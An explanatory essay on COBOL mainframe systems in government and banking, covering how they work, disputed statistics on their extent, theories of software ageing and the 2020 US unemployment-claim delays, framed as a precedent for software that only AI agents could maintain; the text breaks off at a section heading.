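# COBOL mainframes in government and banking as a precedent for systems only AI agents can maintain

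## What a COBOL mainframe system is and where such systems still run

A mainframe is a large central computer for processing high volumes of transactions reliably. Most mainframes in use today belong to IBM's Z line. Much of their software is written in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), a programming language for business records and calculations. According to IBM's *What is COBOL?*, a consortium of government and business organisations that formed in 1959 developed the language, drawing partly on earlier work by the computer scientist Grace Hopper, and the first version came out in 1960. Banks, insurers, tax agencies and benefit offices used it to automate their bookkeeping. Many still run these programs, with decades of additions, to keep accounts, work out benefits and issue payments.

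COBOL mainframe systems are the best-known examples of legacy systems, which are systems of any age that are still in use but that their owners find hard to change or replace. Often, few people on the owner's staff understand the software well enough to alter it. AI models now write and maintain software, and institutions could come to depend on that software in a similar way. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what the COBOL systems are.

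### A benefit payment in COBOL

A COBOL program has four parts, called divisions. The identification division names the program, and the environment division lists the files and devices it uses. The data division describes every item of data, and the procedure division holds the instructions. The invented fragment below shows a data division and a procedure division. It calculates a person's weekly unemployment benefit as half of their former weekly wage, up to $400.

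```
DATA DIVISION.
WORKING-STORAGE SECTION.
01  CLAIM-RECORD.
    05  CLAIM-NUMBER     PIC 9(6).
    05  CLAIMANT-NAME    PIC X(12).
    05  WEEKLY-WAGE      PIC 9(4)V99.
    05  WEEKS-CLAIMED    PIC 9(2).
01  WEEKLY-BENEFIT       PIC 9(4)V99.
01  PAYMENT              PIC 9(5)V99.
```

PROCEDURE DIVISION.
    COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT ROUNDED = WEEKLY-WAGE * 0.50
    IF WEEKLY-BENEFIT > 400.00
        MOVE 400.00 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT
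    END-IF
    COMPUTE PAYMENT = WEEKLY-BENEFIT * WEEKS-CLAIMED.
```

Each PIC clause (short for "picture") sets the shape of a field. 9(6) means six digits, X(12) means twelve characters of any kind, and 9(4)V99 means four digits, a decimal point and two more digits. The V only marks where the point belongs; the record itself has no character for it. A claim by Maria Lopez, who earned $850.50 a week and is claiming for two weeks, takes up exactly 26 characters:

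`204417MARIA LOPEZ 08505002`

The program finds each field by counting positions, because nothing in that line separates the wage from the number of weeks. It halves the wage to $425.25, lowers that to the $400 ceiling, and multiplies by two to get a payment of $800. "Half the wage, at most $400" is a business rule, meaning a rule of law, policy or contract that software carries out.

Fixed positions keep files compact, which mattered when storage was expensive. They also make every program that reads a file depend on the same layout. If the agency has to record weekly wages of $10,000 or more, the wage field needs an extra digit, the weeks field shifts one place to the right, and every program that reads the record needs the new description. A program with the old description would read Lopez's wage as $85.05 and her claim as zero weeks, and unless another check caught the mismatch, it would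 calculate a payment of $0.

COBOL works in decimal digits by default, while most newer languages store fractions in binary. Ten cents has no exact binary form, so sums of money in those languages can pick up tiny errors unless the programmer chooses a special decimal type. IBM counts decimal arithmetic among the reasons financial institutions adopted COBOL. Cobsolete, a blog by a critic of the language, objects that other languages can do the same arithmetic and that decimal digits don't help with thirds. That is correct, but a system that replaces COBOL must still round every payment to the same cent as before. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic translation from COBOL to C, lists decimal arithmetic among the features that do not map cleanly onto mainstream languages, along with the tight coupling between the layout of the data and the logic of the program.

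### From the screen to the overnight run

Lopez sees only the front end, the website or app through which people deal with the agency. The mainframe is the back end, which keeps the records and does the calculations.

When someone submits a benefit claim online, the website passes the entries to the mainframe. CICS, IBM's software for handling online transactions, starts the COBOL program for that kind of request. The program looks up the claim number, checks that the person has not already claimed for the same weeks, writes the new record and returns a confirmation, typically in under a second. CICS does this for thousands of users at once and undoes any partial changes if a transaction fails midway. A clerk in a benefit office may reach the same program through a "green screen", a text-only display common in the 1970s and 1980s.

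The money moves later, in batch processing, when the computer runs many stored transactions together at a set time, often overnight. One program sorts the day's claims, another calculates the payments, and others subtract them from each person's remaining entitlement, write a file of payments for the bank, update the agency's ledger and print letters. The programs run in a fixed order because each one's output is the next one's input, so if the calculation stops, every later program has to wait. The order can also matter legally, for instance where the agency must recover an old overpayment before it pays a new claim.

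COBOL's position is strongest in batch processing. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US retirement and disability benefits, adopted the newer language Java for new projects but planned to keep COBOL for batch processing until something else could match its reliability and throughput, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Software Modernization and Use of Common Business Oriented Language* (2012). The drawback of batch processing is that records lag behind events between runs. *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (Walsh, 2023), testimony to Congress from its audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the lack of a real-time view of a taxpayer's account among the problems of the Individual Master File. That 60-year-old system holds the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) data on individual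 taxes.

A COBOL program on a mainframe also depends on the operating system, CICS, the databases, and the schedule of overnight jobs. IBM argues that translating the language therefore captures almost none of the real complexity. IBM sells the platform and has a commercial reason to stress this, and "almost none" is surely too strong, since the business rules in the code can be complex themselves. But the program does depend on all these other parts, and anyone replacing the system has to deal with them.

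### Old code on new machines

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that shared one instruction set, so a customer could move to a larger model without rewriting its programs. IBM maintained this compatibility in later generations, from System/370 in 1970 to the present Z machines. Engineers added instructions and support for far more memory but kept the old instructions working, so an application program from decades ago can usually run on a new mainframe with little or no change.

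Old code can therefore run on much newer machines. Atruvia, a German company that runs computing for more than 800 banks, handles nearly 100 billion transactions a year on eight IBM z15 machines, a model that dates from 2019, according to IBM's *Banking on mainframe-led digital transformation for financial services*. The US Defense Department manages contracts worth over a trillion dollars with MOCAS, a system that went into service in 1958, before COBOL existed. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) says MOCAS has about 2 million lines of code and is still the same system at its core after repeated moves to faster hardware. Walsh reported legacy applications at the IRS that were between 25 and 64 years old.

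Some mainframe owners let the hardware age along with the software. FedScoop reported in 2025 that GAO had found machines more than two decades old in some of the most critical federal systems. These owners had a choice, because compatibility let them buy faster, more reliable machines every few years without changing the business rules in their programs. Elsewhere in computing, a machine that can no longer be repaired often forces its owner to reconsider the program that runs on it.

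### How much COBOL there is

The best figures come from organisations that counted their own code. SSA had over 60 million lines of COBOL in June 2010, and in November 2011 its inspector general found COBOL in 439 of its applications. The agency gave roughly the same line count in a 2014 report that Increment cites, and Reader Supported News' *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* gives a count of more than 60 million for 2016. For scale, SSA paid out about $930 billion to some 67 million people in 2015, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Modernizing Social Security's Information Technology Infrastructure* (2016). Newer counts are scarce. One reason may be that the agency had not developed a sufficient process for identifying and tracking its legacy systems, as the auditor Ernst & Young concluded in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization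 and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024).

According to Increment, Bank of New York Mellon reported in 2012 that it had 343 million lines of COBOL in 112,500 programs, most of them small modules for routine tasks such as producing a particular report. Some important systems are much smaller. The US government has processed student aid applications since 1973 with a system of about 1 million lines, according to Fortune (2023).

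The IRS's taxpayer data system combines COBOL with assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, according to the National Taxpayers Union, which cites GAO's description. Federal agencies are replacing their old systems slowly. By July 2025, they had replaced or modernised three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in 2019 as most in need of modernisation, FedScoop reported. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) gave a new list of eleven and found that only three had full modernisation plans.

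The evidence for worldwide totals is much weaker. Articles about COBOL commonly state that 220 billion lines are in use, that COBOL handles 95% of ATM transactions and that $3 trillion of commerce passes through it every day. Many credit all three figures to an April 2017 Reuters story, as the blog Polizeros (2017) did within weeks of its publication. The story, which survives in syndication as Firstpost's *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017), includes only the $3 trillion figure, as "an estimated" amount with no source. A copy at Longterm Wiki shows that the story linked to a separate graphic, which may be the source of the other two.

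The 220 billion figure is older than the Reuters report. Bray (2004), in *5,000,000,000 per Year*, heard it from the head of a company that converted legacy software, who attributed it to the research firm Gartner. The same man told Bray that programmers were adding five billion lines a year. If both numbers had been right, and little code had gone out of use, the total in 2017 should have been about 285 billion. Reuters still gave 220 billion that year, and Entin and colleagues repeat it in 2026.

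What Gartner measured is unclear. *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher* (Britton, 2024), by a longtime advocate of the language, dates Gartner's estimate to the 1990s. Cobsolete has a less flattering reconstruction, in which Gartner projected in 1995 that repairing the world's software for the year 2000 would cost $300 billion at a dollar a line, and later writers turned the dollars into lines and assigned half or more of them to COBOL. Parts of that are guesswork by a hostile author, but nobody quoting the figure seems to offer a better explanation of its origin.

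Two industry surveys have since produced new estimates of how much COBOL exists. The Open Mainframe Project, which promotes mainframe software, estimated 250 billion lines in 2021. Its members sent invitations to user groups, Facebook groups and their own contacts, and extrapolated from the hundreds of replies, as TechChannel's *COBOL Survey Results Prove Pervasiveness, Value and a Bright Future* explains. Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, commissioned another survey and announced a total of 775 to 850 billion lines in February 2022, Woodie reported in *Global COBOL Growth Spurs Reevaluation of 'Legacy' Assets* (2022). The Stack put the number of respondents at 1,104, in 49 countries. According to Mortimer and Airey's *How much COBOL is really out there?* (2024), the researchers took each respondent's estimate of the code in their organisation, adjusted it for how unsure the respondent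 was, and weighted the results with market-size figures that Micro Focus itself supplied. Both surveys questioned people who work with COBOL, and they were only a few months apart, so the more than threefold difference between their totals mostly reflects their methods.

The 95% figure has meant different things over the years. In ITWeb's *Cobol here to stay* (2007), a vendor's manager applied it to financial and insurance processing in general, with no mention of cash machines. Cobsolete traces it to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users. If that is right, the figure described companies that already owned mainframes and handled card payments, not the world's ATM traffic. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Mainframe 2020*, which IBM helped to produce, reports that mainframes handle 29 billion ATM transactions a year and that 92 of the world's top 100 banks use them. Heavy use by large banks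 is entirely plausible, but these figures don't show what share of all ATM transactions runs on mainframes, or how much of the work COBOL does.

The $3 trillion a day usually described as commerce cannot be commerce in the ordinary sense. It would come to more than $1,000 trillion a year, while world output in 2017 was around $80 trillion. The figure could describe gross payments, since transfers between banks do reach trillions of dollars a day. IBM's introduction to COBOL gives $3 billion a day, a thousand times less, and nobody seems to have questioned the discrepancy.

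Numbers like these also appear in official documents. In 2012, SSA's inspector general repeated that COBOL processes 90% of financial transactions (from a market research firm's white paper) and that the average American relies on it at least 13 times a day (from a poll that Micro Focus commissioned). None of these totals should be used as evidence, and they aren't needed, since counts from single institutions already show that large payment systems run on tens or hundreds of millions of lines of code.

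### Failing, costly to change, unsafe to change

Walsh notes that US law defines a legacy system as one that is "outdated or obsolete". That wording covers several conditions that need different remedies.

A system fails when it stops working or gives wrong results. In June 2015, a hardware failure in the State Department's old consular systems halted visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas, according to Walsh. New hardware or more capacity can fix such a failure without changes to the business rules. Age alone does not explain a breakdown, since new systems fail too. When unemployment claims piled up in April 2020, New Jersey's governor pointed to state systems more than 40 years old, according to *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* in Communications of the ACM.

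A system may also run well and be expensive to change. SSA's COBOL applications, for example, process the agency's core work, but a contractor, Lockheed Martin, estimated in 2005 that redeveloping them in another language would take 10 to 15 years. SSA's total spending on system maintenance, adjusted for inflation, rose from $89 million in fiscal 2008 to $104 million in fiscal 2010. SSA could not tell its auditors how much of that went to legacy systems, and it rejected their criticism of its costs.

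In the worst case, nobody can change a system safely because no one available can predict what a change will do. Increment explains that a program in older COBOL can jump from almost any point to any other, and any part of it can alter any variable, so a programmer who replaces one piece may disturb another with no visible connection to it. It is hard to establish how many organisations have reached this point. SSA's inspector general cited a 2012 magazine article on unnamed organisations where even experienced programmers could no longer understand the code. SSA answered that it could hire and train enough COBOL programmers and expected no shortfall. Coding Horror's *COBOL*, a blog post for the language's fiftieth anniversary, describes an insurer whose system had a million lines and some 3,000 modifications on top, and whose staff were still adding to it. The documented cases are mostly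 of systems that are costly to change and could become unsafe to change when particular people leave.

The high cost of changing a system produces lock-in, where leaving the system is so expensive that its owner keeps it even when a better one exists. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as reading, changing and testing code. A system is agent-only if its owner's staff could not make a needed change safely and in time without AI agents. A system can meet this definition even if it runs without faults and changes every day.

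## How organisations lose their understanding of their own software

An organisation usually loses its understanding of a system through decades of ordinary maintenance, while the software keeps working. The following history of the benefit program from the earlier example is fictional, but its steps are common.

### One benefit rule and its amendments

In 1990 a policy officer and a programmer turn the law into code: half the weekly wage, at most $400. A manual explains the calculation. In 1996 the legislature grants an extra $15 a week for each child, on top of the ceiling, so the programmer adds the money after the ceiling test and updates the manual. In 2003 the agency settles a lawsuit by workers at a cannery that had under-reported their wages, and agrees to pay them 55% of the recorded wage instead of 50%. A programmer in a hurry adds an exception for the cannery's employer number,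 4471, and the explanation stays in a lawyer's file. In 2010 a savings law requires the agency to round every weekly payment down to a whole dollar. By now nobody is updating the manual. The calculation looks like this:

```
COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT ROUNDED = WEEKLY-WAGE * 0.50
IF EMPLOYER-NUMBER = 4471
    COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT ROUNDED = WEEKLY-WAGE * 0.55
END-IF
IF WEEKLY-BENEFIT > 400.00
    MOVE 400.00 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT
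END-IF
MOVE WEEKLY-BENEFIT TO WORK-AMOUNT
COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT = WORK-AMOUNT + 15 * CHILDREN
```

The line with WORK-AMOUNT implements the savings law, though it contains no explicit rounding instruction. The data division, perhaps a thousand lines earlier, defines that field as four digits with no decimal places, so the program drops the cents when it copies the number there. The programmer did this before adding the money for children, which was safe because $15 is a whole number of dollars.

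Suppose the legislature changes the allowance to $12.50. A new programmer finds the 15, replaces it and checks that the program runs. A claimant with a wage of $600 and one child then gets $312.50, although the savings law allows only $312. The exception for employer 4471 is harder to judge, because the cannery may have closed and the agency may have given its number to another firm. The programmer can see what the line does but not whether the settlement still requires it, so the cautious choice is to leave it alone.

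By this time the policy officer has retired and the manual describes a different calculation from the one the software performs. When managers want to know how the agency works out a benefit, they ask a programmer to read the code. The code has become the only complete record of the policy, and it includes mistakes. In *Misunderstanding the Need for "COBOL Programmers"*, Maher (2020) described the business processes of unemployment offices as "entombed in old COBOL code".

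In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas gave some reasons why documentation falls out of date. Maintenance programmers are in a hurry to fix a fault or add a feature. When they do write something down, they often add a memo instead of updating the existing documents. Where a contract requires documentation, the supplier may hire a technical writer who does not understand the system, and the programmers ignore the result because it is inaccurate.

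### What Lehman, Parnas and Naur predict

The oldest of the main theories about this process grew out of data on OS/360, the operating system IBM wrote for its System/360 machines. Belady and Lehman (1976) analysed 21 of its releases in *A model of large program development*. They proposed that a system in use keeps changing until its owner judges it cheaper to "freeze and recreate it", and that its disorder grows unless someone works specifically to reduce it. They also found signs of a limit on how much change the organisation could absorb. Most releases added no more than about 400 modules. Of the three that added more, one needed an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two brought delays and disappointing performance. After the last of the three, IBM had to divide the operating system into at least two.

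By the time of Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) there were eight laws, for programs that solve a problem or do a job in the real world. Four of them bear directly on the benefit program:

- **Continuing change:** people must keep adapting a program that is in use, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
- **Increasing complexity:** each change adds complexity unless someone works to hold it down, and that work takes effort away from new functions.
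- **Conservation of familiarity:** the amount of change in successive releases stays roughly constant. Lehman's explanation is that the people involved can only learn so much at a time.
- **Declining quality:** every program contains assumptions about the world, and more of them become false as the world changes.

The other four laws concern the steady growth of functions, a roughly constant rate of work, and the self-regulation and feedback that Lehman saw in the process.

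These laws imply that after a system's authors leave, the demand for changes continues, but the people making them can absorb less at a time. Assumptions that only the authors knew about, such as an allowance being in whole dollars, become false while nobody is checking them.

It is open to dispute how far these are laws. Lehman wanted a scientific theory whose regularities would hold for whole classes of projects (Herraiz 2013), but the evidence is weaker than such a theory would need. Critics objected that the data were too few and might reflect the habits of one company. Lehman replied that he had never derived the laws from statistical models, because even the best of the roughly five systems had only about twenty data points. He admitted that intuition had helped him choose the word "law".

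Better data came from a telephone switching system with millions of lines of code and more than fifteen years of change history. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 1998) found "mixed but on the whole persuasive" evidence of decay in that system, and hints that maintenance aimed at improving the code could slow it. Among thirty open-source web applications, however, change and growth continued as Lehman predicted, but complexity did not generally rise. Lehman's second law allows for this if someone tidies the code, which an agency that only adds exceptions does not do.

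Parnas put more weight on who makes the changes. He argued that software ages in two ways. The first happens when its owner leaves it alone. A program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The second is "ignorant surgery", his term for changes made by people who do not know the design idea behind the program. To understand the program after that, someone must know the original rules, which the later programmers never learned, as well as the exceptions, which the original designers don't know. As a result, "nobody understands the modified product".

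Once a system's original programmers have left, an organisation can either let it become outdated or keep updating it until it becomes incomprehensible. A benefit agency cannot let its system become outdated, because the law keeps changing. Parnas also expected such programs to grow, since adding new code is easier than altering old code that few people understand.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, not the program text. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of code matches and why the piece is as it is. The programmer can also judge how a new demand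 resembles what the program already does. Naur held that this last ability can't be written down as rules, any more than the ability to recognise a face can.

His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group had written it, and another wanted to extend it. The second group was highly motivated and had the annotated code, full documentation and written discussions of the design. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

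Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. By this definition, the benefit program may have been dead since 2010, even though it paid every claimant correctly. Naur's idea also raises a question about code written by AI agents, because the staff of the organisation that owns the code may never have held its theory.

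Parnas and Naur disagreed about whether newcomers can recover what the original programmers knew. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the existing code and solve the problem afresh. Parnas recommended documenting old programs retroactively, and reported an experiment in which he asked an undergraduate to document a broken program whose author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine, suggested some changes, and got the program working again.

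Parnas's evidence is one student and one program of unstated size, and Naur's cases come from his own experience and that of people he knew, so neither settles the matter. But the cannery example suggests that each is partly right. Careful analysis can recover what the code does, as it did for Parnas's student, but not a reason that nobody wrote into the code. For that, the agency needs the lawyer's file or somebody who remembers the case. Naur's advice to start afresh has the same difficulty, because the new team would need a statement of the problem, and the agency's only complete statement is the old program.

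### How many people still know the system

In spring 2020, some US states disclosed how few people maintained their unemployment systems. Colorado had one full-time programmer for its COBOL system and was bringing another back to help during the pandemic, a state spokesperson said in *Unemployment checks are being held up by a coding language almost nobody knows* (The Verge, 2020). Rhode Island had three. California relied on long-standing contracts with outside firms. The Verge found at least 12 states that still used COBOL somewhere in these systems but gave staff numbers for only a few, so Colorado may be an extreme case.

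An organisation can lose its understanding of a system without ever deciding to. If 20 experts understand the system and 10% of those who remain leave each year without being replaced, about 7 are left after ten years (20 × 0.9¹⁰) and two or three after twenty. If only two of the original experts knew each part of the system, and people leave independently of one another, about 42% of the parts have no expert after ten years. Real departures are probably less evenly spread, since people whom an agency hired together tend to retire together.

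Some systems start with a single expert. Jed Wagner built the software that tracks appeals over US veterans' benefits and then maintained it alone for about thirty years, according to an interview in Logic, *Jed Wagner on Being the Sole Maintainer of the Veterans Appeals System* (2020). The software began as a way to find paper files for an office of 400 people, and Wagner added modules until about 17,000 people used it. "I painted myself into a corner," he said, and he knew of colleagues at the Department of Veterans Affairs who were probably the only people able to maintain their own systems. His case went well, in that he stayed long enough to show the developers of the replacement what his system did and what theirs would have to handle.

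Most recent survey data on mainframe staff come from vendors, and they show a younger workforce than the stereotype. The software company BMC surveyed more than 1,000 mainframe practitioners and stakeholders in 2025, and 66% were millennials or younger, up from 37% in 2018, according to BetaNews' *Younger generations embrace the mainframe*. In the 2018 survey, 47% of mainframe staff were 50 or older. A source quoted by TechChannel (2025) calls the change since then "a complete handover".

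Kyndryl, which sells mainframe services, including help with modernisation, surveyed 500 business and IT leaders in 2025. Its *Mainframe modernization delivers big ROI* (2025) reports that 70% of organisations were struggling to find people with the right mix of skills and that 74% relied on outside providers for help with modernisation.

The Arcati user survey, covered by the trade publication Planet Mainframe, falls somewhere between the two, with about 39% of respondents having some shortage of skills. Planet Mainframe's *Mainframe Workforce Signals Are Shifting in 2026* (2026) describes pressure mainly where mainframes connect to cloud platforms and other newer technology, rather than a general shortage of mainframe expertise. However, its *Arcati 2026* (2026) reports that experienced staff still make the high-impact decisions and that newcomers often work beside them before working alone.

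These findings are compatible because hiring can keep the number of staff constant while knowledge of a particular system declines. If the agency in the illustration replaces everyone who leaves, it still has 20 people after ten years, but 13 of them were not there for most of the system's history. Whether they understand the system depends on how much time they spent working with the remaining seven, which is also Naur's condition for keeping a program alive. None of the survey results measures this, and neither does an estimate by the vendor Micro Focus that two million people work with COBOL. Increment cites that estimate and adds that probably only a small proportion of them write or modify code.

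### Knowing COBOL and knowing the system

Press coverage in 2020 often blamed the shortage on the language, with some justification. The Verge reported that universities had not taught COBOL for decades, and that early programmers learned on the job, documented little, and sometimes wrote programs in large chunks that broke when a newcomer changed them. The unrestricted jumps and shared variables of older COBOL make such breakage more likely.

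But people learn the language quickly. An interviewee in TechTarget (2020) said most developers can pick it up fairly easily and compared its step-by-step style to JavaScript. When states called for help, IBM offered a free beginners' course and a forum for experienced programmers (Strategic Finance, 2020). IBM has an interest in making COBOL look easy, but Wagner's experience supports the claim. He had a business degree and one college computing course when a contractor that deliberately chose non-technical applicants hired him and about a dozen others and taught them to program. His first job was on COBOL applications for the navy.

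*Built to Last* (2020), an essay by the historian Mar Hicks excerpted by Bunk, describes a similar class at an Indiana utility company, where trainees with no computing experience would soon have been writing COBOL. Hicks describes the language as quick to start with but slow to master. Pam Foltz, a retired programmer, told Hicks that almost anyone with a decent grasp of programming could understand a COBOL system's code decades after it was written.

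Foltz's claim is about how well-written COBOL works. A reader who has never seen the language can guess that `IF EMPLOYER-NUMBER = 4471` checks for a particular employer, but a COBOL course can't teach them why the line is there.

Systems in other languages have the same problem, which is stronger evidence that COBOL isn't the main cause. Wagner's system ran for its last decades on an Oracle database and PowerBuilder, a development tool from the 1990s. The French income tax calculation is written in M, a language no other system uses. In a mailing-list discussion, *Logic magazine n°11* (2020), Denis Merigoux described how, as a doctoral student, he had worked out how M behaved and written a new compiler for it, which he considered far better than the official one. One outsider was therefore able to deal with an obscure language, but Merigoux later worried about whether governments could keep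 such programs in step with changes in tax law.

An agency can replace lost COBOL skills by hiring a programmer who knows the language or training one. Replacing lost knowledge of its own system takes longer, because the only people it can hire who already know the system are those who used to work on it.

### Maintenance as low-status work

Historians of computing point to the low standing of maintenance work to explain why owners failed to protect this knowledge. Ensmenger (2008), in *Fixing things that can never be broken*, argues that programmers saw maintenance as boring because it seldom involved design. It was also risky, because they had to work on live systems where a mistake had immediate consequences. Yet by his account maintenance has taken 50% to 70% of all software spending since the early 1960s. In one study he cites from the early 1980s, emergency repairs made up at most a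 fifth of maintenance work, and most of the rest was adapting programs to new laws, markets and ways of working.

Organisations could have neglected maintenance despite these figures, because an agency can spend heavily on changing its software and very little on keeping it understandable. In the benefit program, each amendment counts as maintenance, but updating the manual would have been an extra expense with no visible effect on the next payment. Parnas heard a similar reason from commercial developers, who neglected documentation because it would not speed up the next release.

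Ensmenger quotes a 1981 study by the US National Science Foundation, which warned that within 20 years American industry and government could depend on "unstructured, hard-to-maintain, impossible-to-replace programs written in Fortran and Cobol". The study presented this as a Cold War problem because the Soviet Union might end up with better-structured programs.

Hicks also argues that prestige mattered. Women did much of the early programming, and employers regarded it as routine work. The men who entered the field in the 1960s wanted it to count as a science, and many looked down on COBOL partly because outsiders could learn and read it. Programmers are easier to replace when anyone can follow their code. Hicks interviewed about a dozen programmers, which is enough to document the attitude but not to show how many agencies lost staff because of it. Funding is a more direct cause. The Verge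 reported that Congress had steadily cut money for the states' modernisation projects over 25 years. Hicks, who blames neglect more than COBOL for the failures of 2020, calls for "paying for people, not just for products" in a passage that Seenthis reproduces.

Naur similarly concluded from his theory that if the knowledge is in people's heads, an employer cannot treat programmers as interchangeable parts and should give them permanent positions with a status like that of engineers or lawyers. The Department of Veterans Affairs has moved the other way. Logic reports that Wagner spent his career on one system, whose successor will pass from one fixed-term employee to the next.

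## What happened to state unemployment systems in 2020

In spring 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic forced US unemployment offices to handle many times the usual number of claims while paying benefits under rules Congress had just passed. Each state runs its own unemployment insurance system within a federal framework, and 28 of the 50 still used COBOL. Payments fell weeks or months behind across the country, and several governors blamed COBOL.

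### From web form to payment

Suppose Maria Lopez, the fictional claimant who earned $850.50 a week, loses her job in late March 2020. She starts at the state's website, which can handle only a limited number of visitors at a time. If she gets through, the mainframe looks up the wages her employer has reported and checks whether she qualifies. If everything matches, an overnight run pays her. If something doesn't match, for example because her employer disputes the reason she left, a staff member decides the claim.

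The surge in claims hit websites and phone lines first. New Jersey's claims rose by 1,600% in a week, according to the state's labor commissioner, Robert Asaro-Angelo. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* reported that more than 575,000 residents had filed since mid-March, and that Asaro-Angelo advised applicants to try the website early in the morning or late in the evening. Kansas received 877,000 phone calls in one day, Governor Laura Kelly said in a PBS NewsHour report by Booker.

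Nationally, claims rose from fewer than 1 million in February to nearly 19 million in April (Gelman, Orlando and Patki, 2024, *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*). Every week from late March to December brought more new claims than any week between 1967 and the pandemic, according to *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Some claims came from people who had already filed and didn't know whether their first attempt had worked, so the delays added to the load.

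The CARES Act, the relief law Congress passed in late March, put a second load on the systems. It added $600 a week to every benefit, extended payments by 13 weeks, and created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed, gig and contract workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover. An agency can ease a surge in claims by adding servers and phone staff, but it needs someone who understands the existing rules well enough to change the program and test it when new ones are added. For example, a self-employed driver has no employer to report wages, so a program that begins by looking up those reports will find none.

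The share of claims that states paid within 21 days fell from about 97% in March 2020 to about 52% in June. Gelman and colleagues measured the harm using records of payroll debit cards, which many people without bank accounts use. They compared claimants who were paid late with those paid on time, allowing for differences between states. Those who waited, typically about five weeks, cut their spending by 46 cents for every dollar of missing income. Their spending recovered when the back payments arrived. These claimants had low incomes and few other resources, so better-off claimants may have cut back less.

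### Why everyone got the same $600

Many drafters of the CARES Act knew how old the state systems were. According to Navarrete, they wanted to raise the replacement rate, the share of past wages that benefits replace, but this would have been difficult for the states and would have greatly delayed the money. Congress therefore gave every claimant the same extra $600 a week from April to the end of July 2020. After a gap, a $300 supplement lasted until summer 2021.

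The fictional benefit program shows why a percentage was harder to implement than a flat sum. To replace Lopez's full wage, a programmer would have to change the 50% rate, lift the $400 ceiling, decide what to do about the cannery exception, and test all of it. A flat sum can be added after the program finishes its usual calculation.

The flat sum had a drawback, which was that it ignored what people had earned. Lopez would get $400 plus $600, or $1,000 a week, after losing a job that had paid $850.50. A part-time worker who had earned $300 a week would get $750, two and a half times the old wage. The median recipient received more from unemployment insurance than from their previous employer, according to research that Navarrete cites.

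Navarrete's source for the reasoning is one participant, Wendell Primus, then senior policy adviser to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Congress had also added a flat $25 a week in 2009, during the previous recession, so habit may have played a part. But $25 was too small to lift many people above their old wages, and at $600 the drafters had a much stronger reason to prefer a percentage. If Primus is right, the limits of old software shaped benefits in all 50 states, including the 22 that had already left COBOL, because Congress needed a rule that the slowest states could apply quickly.

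### The website, the mainframe or the upkeep

New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for COBOL programmers on 4 April 2020, according to Strategic Finance's *COBOL the everlasting software*. He did not say what was wrong with the code. WHYY's only explanation was that, according to experts, the code might not have been designed to handle tens of thousands of applications at once. Kansas's governor, Laura Kelly, also blamed COBOL, though she told PBS that so many calls and applications would overwhelm even a good system.

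Bill Hinshaw disagreed. He runs COBOL Cowboys, a Texas company that connects organisations with freelance COBOL programmers, and he had been in contact with New Jersey. He told Communications of the ACM that the state's mainframe had processed every claim that reached it. He blamed the front-end websites, whose designers, he said, had expected a few hundred claims a week. In CIO Dive he called COBOL "a perceived scapegoat". But in Booker's report he said that New Jersey was running 40-year-old machines that could become overloaded because they had only one processor. That is inconsistent with blaming the front end, since an overloaded mainframe is a back-end problem. Hinshaw also earns his living from COBOL, so he had a reason to defend it.

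Mar Hicks made the front-end argument in more detail in the essay that Bunk excerpted. Citing an article in Wired, Hicks wrote that New Jersey's errors and slowdowns came from the website, which ran on the newer language Java, while the COBOL back end stayed stable. Hicks also reported that scores of COBOL programmers offered to help but the states turned out not to need them. Ad Hoc, a government software contractor, likewise wrote in its blog post *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) that New Jersey hired no COBOL developers. It blamed a system that could not process online forms on a large scale.

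Others blamed neglect. Route Fifty's *What crashing COBOL systems reveal about applications maintenance* (2020) argued that mainframes can typically handle more transactions than cloud systems, and that some states had failed to update and maintain their COBOL code. Hicks partly agrees, but blames the neglect on budget cuts that removed the maintenance staff. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* supports the point about staffing, since officials in the six states it studied described shortages of experienced staff as well as computer problems.

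These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages of a claim. Lopez may be waiting because she cannot file, or because she has filed and the agency has not paid her. A weak website explains a delay in filing but not a delay in payment. Hinshaw's statement that the mainframe "processed" every claim doesn't rule out a payment delay, since a mainframe can accept a claim in under a second and then queue it for a human decision. The Labor Department's figures on late payments count only the time after a person has successfully filed, so if COBOL states were slower on that measure too, the websites cannot have been the whole problem.

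### What COBOL states lost

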